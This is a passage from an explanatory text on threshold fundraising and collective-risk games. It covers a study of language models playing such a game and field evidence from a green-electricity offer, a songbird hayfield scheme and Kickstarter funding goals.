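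The same model predicts a total of only $11 when the range stays at $0–240, yet groups gave $101. Uncertainty did much less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's 100–200 treatment, where groups had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. Repeated play may have helped, since players could respond to what others gave. The lower end of the range probably mattered too, because every dollar lowered the risk of loss when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, whereas the first 100 chips in the 100–200 treatment did not.

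### The same game played by language models

Companies increasingly use language models to make decisions for people, so Huynh and colleagues had five of them play the collective-risk game. Before every round, they told the models the rules and the full history of contributions. They varied the risk of collective loss from 0% to 100%.

Four of the five models gave about 20 units each, the equal share, at every positive risk. They did so even at a 10% risk, where giving nothing would have left each player with 36 units on average instead of 20. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and contributions protected nothing. The instructions hinted at an equal split, but the models gave no less when the researchers removed the hints. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models gave much less at zero risk. Under these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk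 and the equal share at high risk.

An exact equal split worked well until one player gave less. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game, but groups with Qwen3-235B in place of one of the six succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players give 20 units each, the group collects 118, which is 2 units short of the target, and loses the benefit of everything it has contributed.

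Groups that gave more than necessary could still reach the target with the same partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gave about 21 units each, so five of them and one Qwen3-235B agent would collect about 123, which shows that a small excess was enough. Grok 4.20 agents gave about 35 units each, far more than they needed to cover any late shortfall. Their own groups always reached the target, but averaged over all risk levels they kept only 5 units per player, compared with 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 11 for Qwen3-235B, whose own groups almost always failed.

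## Evidence from real fundraising

When a charity, an electricity company or an inventor announces a funding target, people give their own money instead of an experimenter's, and nobody knows how much each of them values the project. Researchers have studied such appeals by making real offers to the public and by collecting data from crowdfunding sites.

### Green electricity

In the 1990s the Niagara Mohawk Power Corporation, an electricity company in New York State, invited customers to pay an extra $6 a month for a programme called GreenChoice. The target was $864,000, the amount 12,000 customers would pay in a year. The company would use the money to plant 50,000 trees and fund a renewable energy plant for 1,200 homes. If too few customers joined, it would return all the money. It would spend any excess on more trees or on renewable power for more homes.

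Rose, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, tested this offer by telephone before the company, which was in financial difficulty, ended the programme. They described GreenChoice to households around Buffalo and asked whether they wanted to join, explaining that the company would receive the names of those who did. Of the 142 people who completed the interview, 29 (20%) signed up. Counting everyone who declined or broke off the interview as a refusal lowers the rate to 16%. To reach its target, the programme needed only 1% of the company's customers to join.

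If 16% of all 1.2 million customers had joined, they would have paid about $14 million in a year, sixteen times the target. The company could not expect this because few customers knew that GreenChoice existed. None of the 142 people remembered hearing of it, and the sign-up rate from the company's leaflets and bill inserts was below 3.3%. Experimenters avoid this problem by bringing the whole group into one room.

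The company never collected any money, so some of the 29 might have backed out. About 5% of the people who signed up for a similar scheme in Traverse City, Michigan, backed out.

The effect of the target itself is harder to judge because every household heard the same offer. Programmes without a target had sign-up rates of 5.6% to 10% when customers were fully informed, but they also differed in other ways. When Rose and colleagues asked about the target, 16% of people said it made them more interested and 27% said less. For the refund, the figures were 46% and 9%. However, people who liked the target were clearly more likely to join, while people who liked the refund were not.

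Rose and colleagues also tested similar rules on 100 students. Each had $5 and could pay $3 to join, and the project went ahead if at least 40 joined. The project was worth between $0.50 and $5.50 to each student, for a step return of 2.5. Forty-seven students joined. The seven surplus fees cost the group nothing, because each one brought all 100 students a bonus of 3 cents each.

Some students joined even though the project was worth less to them than the fee, and others stayed out even though it was worth more. The two groups roughly cancelled out. No student answered 39 when asked how many others they thought had joined, although that was the only number at which their own fee would have decided whether the project met its threshold.

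Two local utilities that used targets reached them, and both had a way of limiting excess contributions. Traverse City's utility stopped taking members once 200 customers had agreed to pay about $7.58 a month for a windmill. Fort Collins, Colorado, set a series of targets for up to three wind turbines, so money beyond the first target could count towards the next turbine. By early 1997 it had enough customers for two.

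### Hayfields for songbirds

In 2007 and 2008, Swallow, Anderson and Uchida (*The Bobolink Project*, 2012) wrote to households in Jamestown, Rhode Island, asking them to help pay farmers to leave hay standing from late May to early July. Mowing in those weeks destroys nearly all the nests of the bobolink, a songbird that nests in hayfields. The researchers randomly assigned households to groups, each responsible for one field. Residents sent a cheque or credit card authorisation with their offer and got their money back if their group didn't raise enough.

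| Year | Households contacted | Households that offered money | Total offered | Fields funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,741 | 203 | $9,763 | 3 of 6 |
| 2008 | 2,684 | 141 | $6,555 | 2 of 4 |

Half of the fields failed, and they accounted for 45% of the money offered over the two years. The success rate is close to those of Marks and Croson's student groups, but this may be a coincidence, because the researchers used grant money to lower the thresholds. They also left the thresholds out of the letters to protect the farmers' privacy, so residents could not work out an equal share or judge how much the group needed from them.

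All the payment rules limited what people paid, so no household lost money to excess contributions. Some groups had a proportional rebate. In others, everyone who offered at least a common price paid exactly that price, and people who offered less paid nothing. The common-price rule drew offers about $15 lower on average, and in 2008 a price cap like the bid-cap rule replaced it. A fourth rule charged people only if the group needed their offer to reach the threshold.

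In theory, people do best under the fourth rule by offering the full amount the field is worth to them, so the researchers hoped to use it to measure true value. But average offers under the proportional rebate and the price cap were, if anything, higher. Swallow and colleagues suspect that residents did not see the advantage of an honest offer when they read about an unfamiliar rule just once, in a letter.

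The way the researchers asked for money affected offers more than most of the payment rules did. Some residents chose from a list of amounts or wrote in their own, while others could only accept or refuse a single amount. The researchers estimated that people were willing to offer about $30 more when they faced a single amount. In the version published in 2018, Swallow and colleagues concluded that many residents who could choose an amount were "cheap riding", or giving something, but less than the project was worth to them. In Jamestown, then, people held back more often than they gave extra as insurance.

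Refunds and rebates may also put off some donors. Some residents who got money back said they would have preferred not to. The response rate, which includes people who replied "no, thanks", fell from 13% in the first year to 8% in the second. Swallow and colleagues mention this reaction as one possible reason, along with a local dispute over farmland conservation and an increase in free riding.

The project later expanded to Vermont. *Making markets for private provision of ecosystem services* (Chakrabarti, Chase and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project matched pledges from the public with bids from landowners. When many landowners bid, money left over after paying for one field can go towards another.

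### How close crowdfunding totals come to the goal

Kickstarter is the largest crowdfunding site where founders sell a planned product in advance or ask for donations. Founders set a goal and a deadline and receive the pledges only if the total reaches the goal in time.

Mollick (2014), in *The dynamics of crowdfunding*, analysed 48,526 American projects from 2009 to 2012, of which just under half reached their goals. A quarter of the successful projects finished no more than 3% above the goal, and half finished no more than about 10% above it. Only one in nine raised at least twice the goal. Failed projects raised 10.3% of the goal on average, and only 3% of them raised half.

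Deb, Öry and Williams (2021), in *Aiming for the Goal*, found the same clustering near zero and at the goal in 30,897 campaigns from 2017 and 2018. They checked each campaign every twelve hours and separated purchases from donations by comparing the total raised with the number of products sold. The separation is approximate because they had to estimate shipping charges. For successful campaigns that lasted 30 days, the results depend heavily on when the campaign reached its goal:

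| Goal reached | Campaigns | Average total, as a multiple of the goal | Average share from donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first three days | 1,371 | 7.4 | 10% |
| In between | 3,123 | 1.5 | 22% |
| In the last three days | 2,236 | 1.1 | 37% |

A few huge successes raise the average for early finishers, half of which raised no more than 3.3 times their goal. Even so, these averages imply that the fastest fifth of the campaigns produced more than 80% of the excess, measured in multiples of the goal. Most of the money in those campaigns came from people buying a product. Campaigns that relied most on donations ended close to their goals.

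Deb and colleagues estimate that 73% of the campaigns that succeeded at the deadline would have failed without donations. Donors, who are often the founder's friends and family, seem to make up the shortfall, much as the last player does when people give in a fixed order.

Founders might also fill the gap between pledges and the goal themselves. Kickstarter tries to prevent this, and Mollick looked for signs of it. Small projects are the easiest to top up, so if founders did this often, small failed projects should have ended further from their goals than large ones. Instead, failed projects with goals under $1,000 had raised 15% of their goal on average, compared with 10% for larger ones. The test is weak because it cannot rule out that founders gave money to relatives to pledge for them.

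### Giving before and after the goal

Backers can see the running total, and many seem to respond to it. In *Prosocial Goal Pursuit in Crowdfunding*, Dai and Zhang (2019) recorded the progress of 28,591 Kickstarter projects every 30 minutes and concluded that backers want to help founders as well as get a product. According to *Olin research* (2019), an Olin Business School article about the study, projects raise money faster just before they reach the goal.

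Deb and colleagues observed a jump in both purchases and donations in the twelve-hour period when a campaign reached its goal. They suggest that Kickstarter may promote campaigns close to success. Part of the jump may be a statistical effect, because a campaign is more likely to reach its goal during a period of unusually heavy giving.

After Kickstarter campaigns reached their funding goals, donations fell sharply and purchases continued at a lower rate. Donations fell or stayed at zero in 77% of campaigns. Most donors therefore seem to give to help a project succeed, not for the pleasure of giving.

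Donations fall after a campaign reaches its goal, but purchases fall too, which weakens the evidence that donors stop because they have got what they wanted. Buyers can be more confident of getting the product once a campaign has succeeded, so success alone should not put them off. Deb and colleagues suggest that purchases fall because founders advertise less after reaching the goal and the cheapest offers sell out. Less advertising would also reduce donations, so satisfied donors would not account for all of the fall in donations.

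### When extra money is waste

Money above the goal on Kickstarter often buys a product, unlike in the standard game. Suppose a designer needs $4,000 to develop a board game and $30 to make each copy. Copies sell for $50 and the goal is $10,000, so 200 buyers are enough. If 300 people buy a copy, the campaign ends 50% above its goal. Of the extra $5,000, $3,000 pays for the additional copies and the designer keeps $2,000. If a copy is worth $60 to each buyer, the 100 additional sales raise welfare by $3,000.

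Extra money can also improve the project. Some founders announce "stretch goals", higher targets that add features to the product. *Dynamic Goal Setting, Community Feedback, and Project Performance* describes projects that use community suggestions to revise their goals after meeting the first one. Deb and colleagues excluded campaigns that mentioned stretch goals from their main sample, so their figures omit many cases where extra money had an announced use.

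A donation that does not improve the project still makes its founder richer, so whether it counts as waste depends on whose welfare researchers include. In laboratory studies, they include only the players, so tokens that the experimenter keeps are a loss. If they also include the founder, the donation is a transfer and total welfare is unchanged.

Too much money can also cause harm. Mollick followed successful design and technology projects and found that most delivered late. Projects that raised ten times their goal were about half as likely to deliver at any given time as projects that just met it. Late backers may therefore have made everyone wait longer, a harm that the amount raised does not reflect.

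To judge whether money raised above the goal was wasted, a researcher would need to know what the project really cost. A founder who needs $10,000 may ask for $6,000 to improve the chance of success, so the next $4,000 is above the goal but still necessary. The researcher would also need to know what any money beyond the $10,000 paid for, what this was worth to the backers and the founder, and what the backers would otherwise have done with it. A $50 donation to a project that has already reached its goal might have saved another that fell $50 short.

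### What field data cannot settle

Every project on Kickstarter has a goal, and every group in Jamestown had a threshold, so neither source can show how much people would have given to the same project without one. To find out, an organiser would have to make the same appeal to randomly chosen groups, giving a target to some and not to others.

The researchers also did not know what donors expected others to give. A person who sends $80 for a hayfield may be insuring against a shortfall, doing what seems fair or accepting the amount in the letter, and the payment looks the same in each case. Rose and colleagues could compare what students paid with what the project was worth to each student only because the researchers had set those values themselves.

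Uncertainty about values also makes failures hard to interpret. In the laboratory, nearly every project is worth more than it costs, so almost every failure is a loss. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, failed campaigns that offered no bonus still raised about 70% of their target on average. Kickstarter's failed projects raised about 10%, and many were probably worth less to the public than they would have cost. When pledges are refundable, people are better off if such projects fail. Kickstarter's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how much welfare its users lose.
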